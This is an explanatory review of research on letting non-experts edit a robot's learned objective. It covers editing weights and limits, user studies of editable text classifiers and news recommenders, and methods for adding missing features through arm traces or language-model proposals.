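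Luebbers and colleagues used the system to turn an object to fit a rotated crate, lift the arm over a new obstacle and pour into a bowl that had moved. Each edit took about two minutes, including checking the revised path, and needed no new demonstrations. The only user was a member of the research team, so the cases show that the edits can work on a real robot, but not that novices would choose the right limit or apply it to the right part of the motion.

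*Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* had already shown a different kind of repair in 2018. A robot that could open ordinary bottles failed on medicine bottles with a safety lock. A headset displayed the steps the robot had learned, and the user added the missing one, a push. *Explainable OOHRI* offers some evidence from users of augmented reality, but they gave the robot commands and did not edit what it had learned. Virtual labels showed them what the robot could and could not do, and they developed accurate mental models of its limits.

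A height limit is easier to reason about than a weight on height, because "stay above 25 cm" means the same thing whatever else the robot considers, while the effect of a weight depends on the other weights. But a limit cannot express a trade-off, such as keeping the cup low unless that means passing close to the laptop.

### Adjusting a style while the robot works

ACORD is a system that lets users adjust named features of a robot's behaviour during a task. In a 2024 study, 23 people used it to change the style of a painting while the robot traced a shape by itself. They also used an ordinary robot trained by reinforcement learning and a shared-control robot, which combines a person's steering with its own assistance. ACORD gave users the levels of control and expression they preferred. These levels were comparable to those of shared control, and the robot could still do the task without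 continuous steering.

Training has to prepare the policy for such a control. Reinforcement learning normally produces a policy that does a task only in the way that earned the most reward, so a slider added afterwards would have no other behaviour to select. ACORD builds on methods that train a robot to behave in many ways. In a common version, the training software picks a random setting for each practice run and gives it to the policy along with the sensor readings. The robot then earns reward both for doing the task and for matching the setting.

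For example, a drawing robot might earn 10 points for tracing the shape and lose 1 point for every centimetre per second by which its speed differs from the speed setting. If the setting is 8 and the robot draws at 5, it earns 7 points. The setting is an input to the policy, which learns over many runs with different settings to change the robot's speed when the setting changes. After training, the user supplies the setting.

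The user can therefore move the slider, see the brush speed up and move the slider back. Nobody has to know what the weights were during training. But the designer must choose the features beforehand, and a speed slider doesn't help someone who wants the robot to keep away from a laptop. Settings outside the range used in training may also have unpredictable effects.

*PECAN* (2024) lets users choose directly from a range of styles that the robot has learned. In the robot study, the researchers gave each user four target styles to reproduce and displayed the robot's greatest distance from the user to make its current style easier to judge. For the large neural networks that now control many robots, *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that some controls might be possible after training. The researchers reliably steered one model, π0.5, with small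 changes to its internal activity. In another, OpenVLA, the features related to movement were much harder to separate. To use this technical result, users would still need controls with names they understood.

### Stopping the robot and letting it infer the feature

A slider requires the user to know which feature to change. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method, LIFI, in which the user only has to stop the robot when it makes a mistake. The robot then learns a readable feature that describes the failure and uses it to adjust its behaviour. In an experiment with 48 people, a robot performed household tasks better with these features than without them, and participants rated it better on workload, usability and trust.

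*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the design, describes how the inference could work. People would stop the robot, label what was wrong and demonstrate the correct behaviour. One neural network would learn from these examples to predict the label from the robot's movements, the objects' movements and the moment of the interruption. A second network would use this prediction as an extra input when choosing the robot's next action. The tasks were loading a dishwasher, putting bleach on a shelf, sweeping up pretend glass and cutting play dough as if it were cookie dough.

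If a user stops a robot that is holding a knife, the robot might infer that the problem is the knife's orientation and ask whether the user wants to change it. The question lets the user catch a wrong inference. This check matters because the design assumes that people who interrupt in the same situation do so for the same reason, but one person might stop the robot because the blade points at them and another because the slice is too thick.

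In a pilot with 13 young adults, many participants interrupted the robot only after it had failed irrecoverably, for example by sweeping all the glass onto the floor. The robot can learn little from such a late interruption about when things started to go wrong. The researchers planned to add a warning button that would not stop the robot. Participants also disagreed about what counted as a failure. In the bleach task, they gave an average score of 5.6 out of 10 to runs that the researchers had designed as clear failures, because some participants did not mind the robot bumping into things.

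LIFI is closer to teaching than to editing, since the robot chooses the feature and works out how to change its behaviour. Its improvement over a robot without features is evidence that giving the robot a named reason for the interruption helps, but it does not show that people could have picked the right feature themselves. The 2024 plan included a version in which people would pick the feature from a menu. It also included a robot that deliberately named and used the wrong feature, to check whether people just preferred a robot that seemed to respond to them.

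### Edits whose effect comes later

If a user drags a saved pose 3 cm to the left, the gripper goes 3 cm to the left, and if they turn up the speed of a brush, the brush moves faster. Editing a reward function has a less direct effect, because a planner first has to compare the available behaviours under the new scores. The robot may then behave exactly as before or take a completely different path.

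For example, if the user of the cup-carrying robot raises the laptop weight from 2 to 6, the robot still takes path B, so the edit seems to have failed. The edit changes the robot's behaviour only when somebody moves the laptop, as in the earlier example. The robot then takes the detour instead of the direct path. That may happen days later, when the user has forgotten the edit. By then, a user who saw no change might also have raised the weight again and gone too far.

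Changing the reference for a pose in the pose editor doesn't move the gripper on the screen, and has an effect only after an object moves. The most common error persisted in this setting, even though the display showed an arrow to the wrong object. Making an entry visible and easy to change may therefore not be enough if users can't see its effect in the current scene.

Edits to an objective can also interfere with one another. In the FLEX study described earlier, people typed complaints and a language model changed the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that the other methods tested got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected spurious features. In simulation, FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed. The twelve participants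 also rated it significantly better at understanding their intent than a method that could only add features (p = 0.006) and one that could only remove them (p = 0.031). These results strongly support allowing several types of edit.

### Novices and learned weights

A limited search found no studies of novices changing a robot's learned weights, though some may exist. The closest candidates each leave out part of the task. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), users moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one motion to another, and the robot inferred the weights from their answers. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) taught novices how a reward should vary with a robot's distance from its target and the size of its movements, but participants practised giving rewards for particular moments rather than editing weights. Outside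 robotics, people have edited the weights of words in a text classifier, where changing a word's weight directly changes the score of any document that contains it.

*MyoInteract* (2026) suggests that some people want to be able to change reward weights. Twelve people, eight of them novices in reinforcement learning, used sliders to set up a task and train a simulated person to do it. They generally found the sliders intuitive. Most of their suggestions were about changing the reward weights, for instance to make movements less jittery or more natural. One participant also asked for a way to connect the training figures to what the simulated person was doing.

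## Does editing features work better than giving more examples?

Outside robotics, people have edited the features and weights of software that sorts messages, recommends news or decides on loans. In the most direct comparison of editing with giving examples, novices who could edit a message classifier's list of words got better results in half an hour than novices who could only label messages. But when the classifier could use every word instead of a short list, the people who had given more labels got better results. In other studies, some people's edits made the software worse, even when they could see the effects immediately.

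### Correcting an explanation

Explanatory debugging is a cycle in which a system explains its reasons and the user corrects it by changing that explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an engineer, Alice, whose email program sorts messages into folders. When a colleague writes to her about hockey, Alice wants the message in the "sports" folder. If she only moves it there, the program may infer that the sender was the reason rather than the topic, just as a robot may infer the wrong reason for a push on its arm. If the program shows her the words it uses, she can add "hockey" to the list herself.

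Kulesza and colleagues set three requirements for explaining a model to its users. The explanation should be truthful, so a designer should not explain a neural network as if it were a simple decision tree. It should be complete, because users can't correct a feature they can't see. It should also not overwhelm them, which is difficult if a complete explanation has to cover 10,000 features. One solution is to choose a model small enough to show in full.

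They set four more requirements for corrections. Users should be able to correct the explanation directly, without finding a separate control, and to undo the correction easily. The system should honour the correction, since people in an earlier study were put off giving feedback when a learning thermostat seemed to ignore them. The display should also show what each correction has changed, even if the change is small.

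### How a dragged bar changes a prediction

EluciDebug, the program that Kulesza and colleagues built on these principles, looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in the messages already in each folder and combines these counts into a probability that a new message belongs in that folder. For every word on its list, the screen shows one bar per folder, and a higher bar means the word is more typical of that folder. Users can drag the bars and add or remove words.

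The classifier estimates how typical a word is of a folder like this:

probability of word = (virtual count + real count) ÷ (all virtual counts + all real counts)

The real count is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages. The virtual count is normally 1, so that a word that has never appeared in the folder does not rule the folder out.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder. "Ice" accounts for four of the 40 occurrences in each folder, because baseball players put ice on sore arms. Its probability is therefore (1 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.1 in each. If the folders are the same size, a message containing "ice" and no other listed word is 50 per cent likely to be about hockey.

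The user thinks "ice" is better evidence of hockey than that and drags its hockey bar upwards. EluciDebug then raises the virtual count, say from 1 to 11. The probability of "ice" in the hockey folder becomes (11 + 4) ÷ (20 + 40) = 0.25, while in the baseball folder it stays at 0.1. The probability that the message is about hockey is now 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1), or 71 per cent. As a small side effect, the hockey folder's denominator rises from 50 to 60, so every other word's hockey probability falls by a sixth.

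Later labels could outweigh this edit. If the user labelled enough messages to multiply all the real counts by ten, the hockey probability of "ice" would fall to (11 + 40) ÷ (20 + 400), or about 0.12. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the virtual counts in proportion to the real ones. The virtual counts become 110 for "ice" and 200 in total, so the probability stays at (110 + 40) ÷ (200 + 400) = 0.25.

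After each action, green and red arrows show where the classifier's confidence has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages that have changed folder. Users can undo as many edits to the word list as they like. EluciDebug starts with only the ten most informative words to keep the list readable. The researchers had found no improvement with 50 words in their tests.

Few later systems give users such direct control. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compare about two dozen methods for correcting or teaching models through explanations in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, and EluciDebug is the only one they list as letting users adjust the model's parameters. Most of the others turn the correction into new training data or an extra penalty during training. Users can correct neural networks this way, but they can't be sure that the training will have the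 intended effect.

### Half an hour of editing or labelling

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people from the local community and university, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, which let them edit words and label messages. The other 37 used a version with no explanations and could only label messages. Both versions started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

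The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose there are 100 hockey messages, and a classifier puts 80 messages in the hockey folder, and 60 of them belong there. Its precision is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, the share of its hockey predictions that are right. Its recall is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6, the share of the hockey messages that it finds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.9 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1.

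| Average per person | Could edit and label | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | n/a |
| Words removed | 8.2 | n/a |
| Word bars adjusted | 18.3 | n/a |
| F1 gain per action (percentage points) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The editors ended with better classifiers after fewer actions. When the researchers compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the labellers were never ahead. This comparison is fairer than average gain per action, which favours people who do less because the first few labels usually help most. Editors rated their program as more helpful (4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3), and there was no evidence that they found the work harder.

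The test may overstate how much better the editors' mental models were than the labellers', because only the editors had a display of the important words during the test and could have read some of the answers off it. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, then explained how a classifier that had learned from those messages would sort 12 others. The editors scored 52 per cent higher, mostly because they noticed words that had no obvious connection with a topic but happened to occur in the training messages. They got 6.8 out of 8 points for these words, compared with 2.8 for the labellers.

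Editors did badly on the part of the test that the word display did not cover, which was about how the number of messages in each folder affects the classifier's predictions. EluciDebug explained this with a bar chart that was on the screen for half an hour, but editors averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on these questions, and most people in both groups got none right.

### Why more labels won with every word

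After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers using every word in the messages each person had labelled, instead of a short list. The average F1 was then 0.94 for the labellers' classifiers and 0.87 for the editors'.

The classifiers were retrained only on the labels, without any of the edits, so this result doesn't show that labelling works better than editing. The analysis compared people who had given 182 labels with people who had given 47. With equal numbers of actions, the labellers again never did better than the editors.

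The ten-word limit had held the labellers back. Their 182 messages contained evidence about many words, and the classifier had to ignore most of it. Letting it use every word raised their F1 by 0.17. The limit was there to keep the list readable, which helped people edit the model but made their examples less useful.

The editors' results also make a weaker case for editing than their win in the main comparison suggests. Their classifiers scored 0.85 with about 61 word edits and 47 labels. Classifiers trained on the same 47 labels, with every word available and no edits, scored 0.87. At least on this task, a designer could have matched the benefit of the edits by giving the classifier more words. The explanations may still have contributed by helping the editors choose which messages to label.

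Editing tools also seem to have discouraged people from labelling. Three editors labelled no messages, while the least active labeller labelled 56, more than the average editor. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that combining editing and labelling may be best where labelling is quick, and that such a system may need to remind people that labels are useful.

### Some edits did more harm than good

An earlier experiment gives a cleaner measure of what edits add to labels. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built AutoCoder, a program that assigns categories such as "seeking information" to passages in interview-style transcripts. Users could correct a category, highlight the words or punctuation that justified the correction, and delete any of the program's reasons that looked wrong. The researchers then calculated F1 twice for each person, once using only the corrected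 categories and once using the reasons as well.

The 74 participants were students and local residents with no experience of machine learning. Each used two of four versions of the program. In one version, the reasons improved F1 by an average of 18 per cent, but individual results ranged from a 33 per cent loss to a 204 per cent gain. In the other three, the reasons made no significant difference on average, and many of the changes did more harm than good.

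The successful version showed how confident the program was in each prediction and how often it used each category. Two of the unsuccessful versions showed details of the program's logic, such as how the absence of a word affected a prediction and how many passages a reason applied to. One of these also had all the displays from the successful version, but its users still did not improve their classifiers. The researchers think so many displays may have confused people. Participants found the explanations of absent words particularly unhelpful.

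Some displays influenced people in ways the researchers had not intended. When undecided about a passage, one participant relied on the confidence chart and so gave the program's own guess back as a correction. Another, seeing that the program used some categories more than others, felt "an internal drive to want to teach the computer to be equal". Similarly, a robot's owner who is unsure how far a cup should stay from a laptop may accept whatever the current weight implies, or make the weights more equal because a balanced list looks better.

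### Choosing a word to change

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) examined what makes this kind of editing difficult. In the study, 22 students without a computer science background worked in pairs so that they would talk through their reasoning. Each pair spent 40 minutes correcting an email program that sorted messages into five folders. The students could ask why the program had chosen a folder, then drag bars to change the importance of any of about 6,000 words.

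Each pair ran into an average of 29 obstacles, almost twice the number of messages they filed. The most common, at 40 per cent, was choosing which word or message to change. One pair rejected "working", "work" and "scheduling" for a single folder because each word could also belong in another. Another 28 per cent involved working out how a change would affect other predictions, or why it had not had the expected effect. Deciding how far or in which direction to move a bar accounted for 12 per cent.

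People did not run into fewer obstacles as the session went on. When they got stuck choosing a word, they moved on to a specific diagnosis 40 per cent of the time, but 19 per cent of the time they went straight to getting stuck on another choice. The participants were paid and had a partner to help them, but Kulesza and colleagues suspect that someone at home might give up after two or three such failures in a row.

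The pairs most often asked for concrete advice, which made up 42 per cent of their requests for information. They asked which words to change, by how much and what would happen if they did. EluciDebug's short starting list was partly a response to this problem. Software can also suggest entries. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared ways for people to build their own filters for online comments, and its rule-writing tool proposed synonyms for phrases that users had already entered.

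The 2011 study did not focus on accuracy, but Kulesza and colleagues report that some users' corrections had made predictions worse in their group's earlier work. They had also tried combining the weight a user chose with the classifier's own estimate. The resulting weight could be far from the user's choice, which frustrated people because the program didn't seem to do what they told it. However, a system that applies every edit exactly will also apply the harmful ones.

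### Editing a news profile

News recommenders provide the strongest evidence that editing can do harm. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues tested one, YourNews, in 2006 (*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*). It learned a profile of up to 100 weighted words for each topic from the articles a person read. In one version, users could see the words, remove them and add new ones, and the recommendations changed immediately. In the other, the profile worked the same way but users could not see or edit it.

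Ten graduate students in information science collected articles for reports on school shootings and contaminated food, using the editable version for one topic and the ordinary version for the other. With the ordinary version, 87 per cent of the articles they collected were relevant, compared with 75 per cent with the editable one. Their reports also covered fewer of the main events with the editable version: 60 per cent instead of 75 on contaminated food, and 71 per cent instead of 78 on school shootings.

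People who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. On the schools topic, two people changed nothing, and on average 94 and 100 per cent of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. For one person who removed 15 words and added one, the average was 30 per cent. Ahn and colleagues best fitted the pattern across participants by counting each removal as about four times as harmful as an addition. That figure is very rough because it comes from five people per topic. Some people may have edited more because their recommendations were already poor.

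The researchers' partial explanation is that some participants may have edited their profiles to get rid of repeats, because YourNews kept recommending stories they had already read. Suppose someone has read enough about contaminated spinach and removes "spinach". The old articles drop down the list, but so do new ones about the same outbreak. Counting relevant recommendations would make the loss of the old articles look like a failure, even though the user wanted it. But the users' own reports got worse too, so the counting method cannot explain the whole effect.

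Participants rated their overall experience higher with the editable version, at an average of 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.4, but the difference was not significant. Their rating of how useful it was to add words fell from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second. The researchers had expected people to learn from seeing their edits take effect immediately, but concluded that participants probably could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

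Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waern, which found that editing tended to improve poor or incomplete profiles and harm good ones. This may help explain why the YourNews results differ from EluciDebug's. People who edited EluciDebug's starting list removed an average of 7.4 of its ten words and still did better than the labellers. But the program had chosen those words from only ten messages, so there was little useful learning to lose. On YourNews, people were editing profiles that already worked well, since over 90 per cent of the ordinary version's top recommendations were relevant.

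NewsMe, another recommender from the same university, is weaker evidence than it first appears because its users edited examples, not words or weights. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky had 20 graduate students use a version that let them put articles on a "tracked" list or a blacklist and move them later. This version did not perform significantly differently from one that tracked every article a person read.

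Only two people made more than one change to their lists at any stage, and each had the lowest precision on their topic. In the second stage, one of them had a precision of about 10 per cent, compared with 31 to 52 per cent for everybody else. By the third stage, the two were only slightly below the next-lowest users, who had changed nothing, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 per cent on one topic and 5.5 compared with 5.8 per cent on the other. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky advise caution about letting users edit profiles, but two people are too few to show that editing caused the poor results.

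Editing may work better in search systems than in recommender systems. In an older experiment that Ahn and colleagues cite, people performed 15 per cent better when they could see and change the terms that a search engine added to their queries. Di Sciascio and Brusilovsky later found that a search system with several user controls did better than a simpler one when people used all the controls. But their system also drew on information about other users, and people who try every control may be more careful searchers anyway.

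### Finding an unfair weight

In the text studies, people mostly dealt with words they understood. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, gave people a model more like a robot's objective. It approved or rejected loans by weighting 26 features of the applicant and the loan. More than half of the 388 online participants had some experience of programming, AI or statistics.

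The model developed a fault during training. It approved foreign applicants at 72 per cent of the rate for citizens, compared with 85 per cent in the original data. Under a common legal test in the United States, anything below 80 per cent counts as discrimination. Participants had 20 minutes to explore 300 decisions, see the reasons for them, mark them as fair or unfair and suggest new weights.

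On average, participants marked about 28 decisions as fair and 7 as unfair. Many said afterwards that they could not find any systematic errors. Participants also judged fairness by different criteria. For example, 26 per cent mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan, while 16 per cent mentioned equal opportunity. A person who checks only affordability might never compare citizens with foreigners. Similarly, a robot's owner who watches only for spills might never check how close the cup comes to the laptop.

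### From words to robot features

The text experiments probably make editing look easier than it would be on a robot. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately by counting, so removing one word leaves the evidence from the others largely intact. A robot usually fits all its weights together, so one weight may offset an error in another, and editing the first would expose that error.

Suppose the cup-carrying robot's list contains "closeness to laptop" and "closeness to charging cable". The cable lies right beside the laptop, so the demonstrations cannot separate the two features, and the robot learns a weight of 0.8 for the laptop and 1.2 for the cable. Together they act like a laptop weight of 2, and the robot correctly takes path B. The user does not care about the cable and rightly deletes it as a spurious feature, but this makes the robot's behaviour worse. The laptop's weight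 is still 0.8, so path A now has a total penalty of 13.2 and path B has 13.8, and the robot carries the cup right past the laptop.

The robot could avoid this by refitting the remaining weights to the original demonstrations after the deletion. To preserve the user's other edits, it would have to leave any weights they had set by hand unchanged. People could then use edits to show which features matter and examples to show how much.

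Feedback is also harder to provide for a robot. EluciDebug can re-sort more than a thousand messages after each edit, and even a small drag changes the confidence it displays. The cup-carrying robot, however, stays on path B when its laptop weight rises from 2 to 6. Displaying the totals would show that B's lead over path C had shrunk from five units to one, but only for the current table. The study of 409 robot programmers suggests that people have trouble anticipating how several goals will combine, even in a simple simulated house. The news results are also a warning, because immediate feedback helps only if users can recognise an improvement.

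However, examples take longer to produce in robotics. The labellers got through about six messages a minute, whereas each demonstration of assembling a chair took about a minute in the study by Mollard and colleagues. A demonstration can carry more information than a label, but robot owners will still often have few demonstrations, and editing looked most promising when examples were scarce.

The labellers' high score with every word also depended on having thousands of features that nobody had to invent, because the words were already in the messages. A robot, by contrast, has a fixed list of features, and more demonstrations cannot add to it.

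## What if the feature users need is not on the list?

If a robot does not measure something that a user cares about, somebody has to add a feature for it. People can do this without programming, either by moving the robot's arm to show how the feature changes or by describing the feature and letting a language model write the code. In a small study, people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated robot usable features by moving its arm, although the researchers had told them which features to teach. Language models can write code for a wide range of features, but users then have to judge whether the code matches what they meant. In a similar test outside robotics, people often missed serious mistakes.

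### Why the correction lands on the wrong feature

In the earlier example of a missing feature, path B carries the cup over a phone. Path D avoids the phone but is one unit longer, and no laptop weight w makes the robot choose D over B.

A user who pushes the arm away from the phone may make things worse, because the robot will attribute the push to the features it already has. Suppose each push also takes the cup slightly further from the laptop, and the robot raises w by 1.5 in response. After four pushes, w has gone from 2 to 8 and the robot takes path C, which goes all the way round. If C happens to miss the phone, the user may wrongly think the robot has learned to avoid phones. The robot is travelling six units further than it needs to, and it will still carry the cup over a phone left on path C.

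*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a real robot arm. The robot was learning only about distance from the table, and a person pushed it to keep the cup upright. The robot changed the weight on table distance, which was not the problem, and its motion began to oscillate.

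### How a robot can detect a missing feature

A robot can avoid this mistake by checking whether any setting of its weights explains what the person did. In the method of Bobu and colleagues, the probability that a person chooses a path is proportional to exp(−β × cost). If β is 0, the person seems to choose at random. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the path with the lowest cost. Many methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights. A low β for every setting of the weights suggests that the robot's features cannot explain the person's behaviour.

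With w = 2, the four paths cost 18, 15, 20 and 16, which gives these probabilities for B and D:

| β | Probability of choosing B | Probability of choosing D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A demonstration of B fits a high β well, but a demonstration of D does not, because no value of w raises D's probability above 0.05 when β is 3. One demonstration of D is about five times as likely if β is 0 as if it is 3, and five demonstrations are about 4,000 times as likely. The robot then has good evidence that something is missing, though it still can't identify the phone as what matters.

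Pushes need a faster calculation because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues have the robot work out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and somebody pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4. The total force is 5, but a force of 3 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much. The robot's confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of these two forces, which is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways force had been only 1, the difference would have been 10 − 9 = 1 and the confidence 16 times higher. A large difference suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

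The researchers tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people. When the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop and people demonstrated avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their bodies and the robot had no feature for that distance, its confidence was low for every setting.

Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In the first, which used a different starting position, some people who were protecting their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the second, people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature favoured dropping straight to the table and staying there, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit even though the robot had the right feature.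 The robot found the right weights when it combined all 12 demonstrations, but a home user is unlikely to provide so many.

In a separate study, 12 people corrected a real robot arm by pushing it. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. When the relevant feature was missing, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated its confidence, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the robot reduced unwanted learning by largely ignoring pushes that didn't fit its existing features. The cup still tilted, and the robot would need a new feature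 to fix that.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed a method called FERL for teaching the robot the missing feature. When the robot detects that it cannot explain a correction, it asks for "feature traces", in which the user guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the user starts with the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The user repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

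In a trace, the user shows the robot how to measure a feature, not how to do the task. A trace can therefore start with the robot holding coffee over a laptop, which a good demonstration would avoid.

The robot then trains a small neural network that takes in the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, and outputs a value for the feature. Users don't have to supply these values, because the network can learn from the order of the positions on a trace. Each position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 31 recorded positions contains 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 comparisons, and ten such traces contain 4,650.

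For each comparison, the network's outputs give a probability that the earlier position has the higher value:

probability = exp(earlier value) ÷ [exp(earlier value) + exp(later value)]

If the untrained network gives both positions a value of 1, the probability of the observed ordering is 0.5. If training raises the earlier value to 2 and lowers the later one to 0, the probability becomes 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the observed orderings as probable as possible, so the values end up decreasing along each trace.

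If the training used only the order of points within each trace, the network could make one trace fall from 10 to 8 and another from 3 to 1. The end of the first trace would then appear closer to the laptop than the start of the second. The training therefore also pushes the starting points of all traces towards the same high value and the end points towards the same low value. If the starting points are at different heights above the laptop, this also encourages the network to ignore height.

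Finally, the robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight. In the phone example, the robot would learn from the traces what "close to the phone" means, and it would learn from the push it couldn't explain that being close is bad.

### How well novices taught features

Bobu and colleagues tested the teaching step with 12 people aged 18 to 30 from a university campus. All had technical backgrounds but were new to the method. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one.

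Participants first practised by giving ten traces for distance from a person, then saw a three-dimensional display of their traces and the resulting feature. They then gave ten traces for each of three more features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and a version of distance from a person that extended further in front than to the sides. They saw what the robot had learned only after finishing all three, so they could not use the results to improve their teaching.

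The researchers compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions of the robot's hand. Features taught by participants had significantly smaller errors than randomly initialised ones (p < 0.0001). Their errors were much closer to those of features the researchers taught in the same simulator, and did not differ significantly from them (p = 0.0964). With only 12 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that novices taught as well as experts.

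Participants generally found it easy to think of useful traces and complained mainly about the mouse. One said, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult". Guiding a real arm by hand might therefore produce better features. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain of their success before they saw the results, which suggests people had some idea of how well they had done.

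When only one feature was missing, robots that used a participant's feature learned more accurate objectives than a neural network trained on expert demonstrations from a real arm. However, participants supplied only the feature, and experts gave the corrections that set its weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports no reliable advantage over learning from demonstrations when the researchers built whole objectives from participants' features. Errors in several features may have added up.

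Participants in the study also did not have to identify the missing feature themselves. The researchers described each feature and showed them what it looked like, whereas a user at home has only a feeling that something is wrong. Bobu and colleagues assume that people who correct a robot know what they are correcting, but acknowledge that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach this way. Constraints with a sharp boundary may also be tedious to teach.

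Like a push, a trace can teach the robot the wrong thing if several measurements change together. Even with expert traces, the network often learned accidental patterns when it received both the positions and the angles of the arm. The researchers got better results by giving it only the positions or only the angles. A user may therefore have to tell the robot whether a feature concerns where the cup is or how it is tilted, a question most people could answer.

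After teaching, the list has a new entry called something like "closeness to phone", whose weight the user can change. But its definition is a neural network that nobody can read. The user can inspect it only by looking at the values it gives to different positions, as participants did on the display.

### From a sentence to a feature

Describing a feature takes less effort than giving ten traces. A user might say, "Don't carry the cup over my phone." A language model could turn that sentence into a new feature, a weight for the feature, or a complete reward function in code. Each requires decisions that the sentence leaves open.

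To write the feature, the model has to choose which distance to measure. It might write "20 minus the horizontal distance to the phone in centimetres, or zero if that is negative". It could equally use the straight-line distance. When the cup is 30 cm directly above the phone, the horizontal version gives 20, its maximum, but the straight-line version gives 0. A robot using the straight-line version would get no penalty for carrying the cup over the phone at that height. Either version could appear on the user's list as "closeness to phone".

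The sentence doesn't give a weight either. Suppose path B scores 20 on the horizontal version and the other paths score 0. With a weight of p on the new feature and w = 2, B's total cost is 15 + 20p and D's is 16, so the robot takes D only if p is above 0.05. A model that interpreted the request correctly but set p to 0.01 would leave the robot on path B. If the model had measured straight-line distance and the cup passed 30 cm above the phone, no value of p would make the robot take D.

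Asking the model for a complete reward function leaves even more up to it, because it also has to set the trade-offs between the phone, the laptop and the length of the path. The user may already have been happy with some of these trade-offs and never mentioned them.

### Letting a model propose the feature

A demonstration can supply some of what the words leave out. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, which gives a language model a demonstration and the run that scores best under the robot's current objective. The model names one feature, not already on the list, that could explain the difference between them, then writes code to measure it. The robot learns new weights from the demonstrations and produces another run. If this run still differs too much from what the person demonstrated, the process repeats.

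In the phone example, the model's input would show that the person took path D, that the robot preferred B and that only B passes over the phone. The robot fits the weight to the demonstration, so the model doesn't have to set it.

The researchers compared ALGAE with two methods that gave the language model only descriptions of the task and surroundings. In both, the model proposed all the features at once, and in the second it also chose the weights. This table shows the results for a simulated arm carrying coffee after the researchers moved the relevant objects. A score of 1 is the best possible run and 0 is the worst.

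| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposed features | Model proposed features and weights | Random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did much better for the laptop, slightly better for keeping the cup upright, and no better for distance from the person. The methods without demonstrations often produced irrelevant features. On a real legged robot in a cluttered room, for example, the model added the robot's position relative to every object in the scene. A user would see a list of irrelevant features that all sound plausible.

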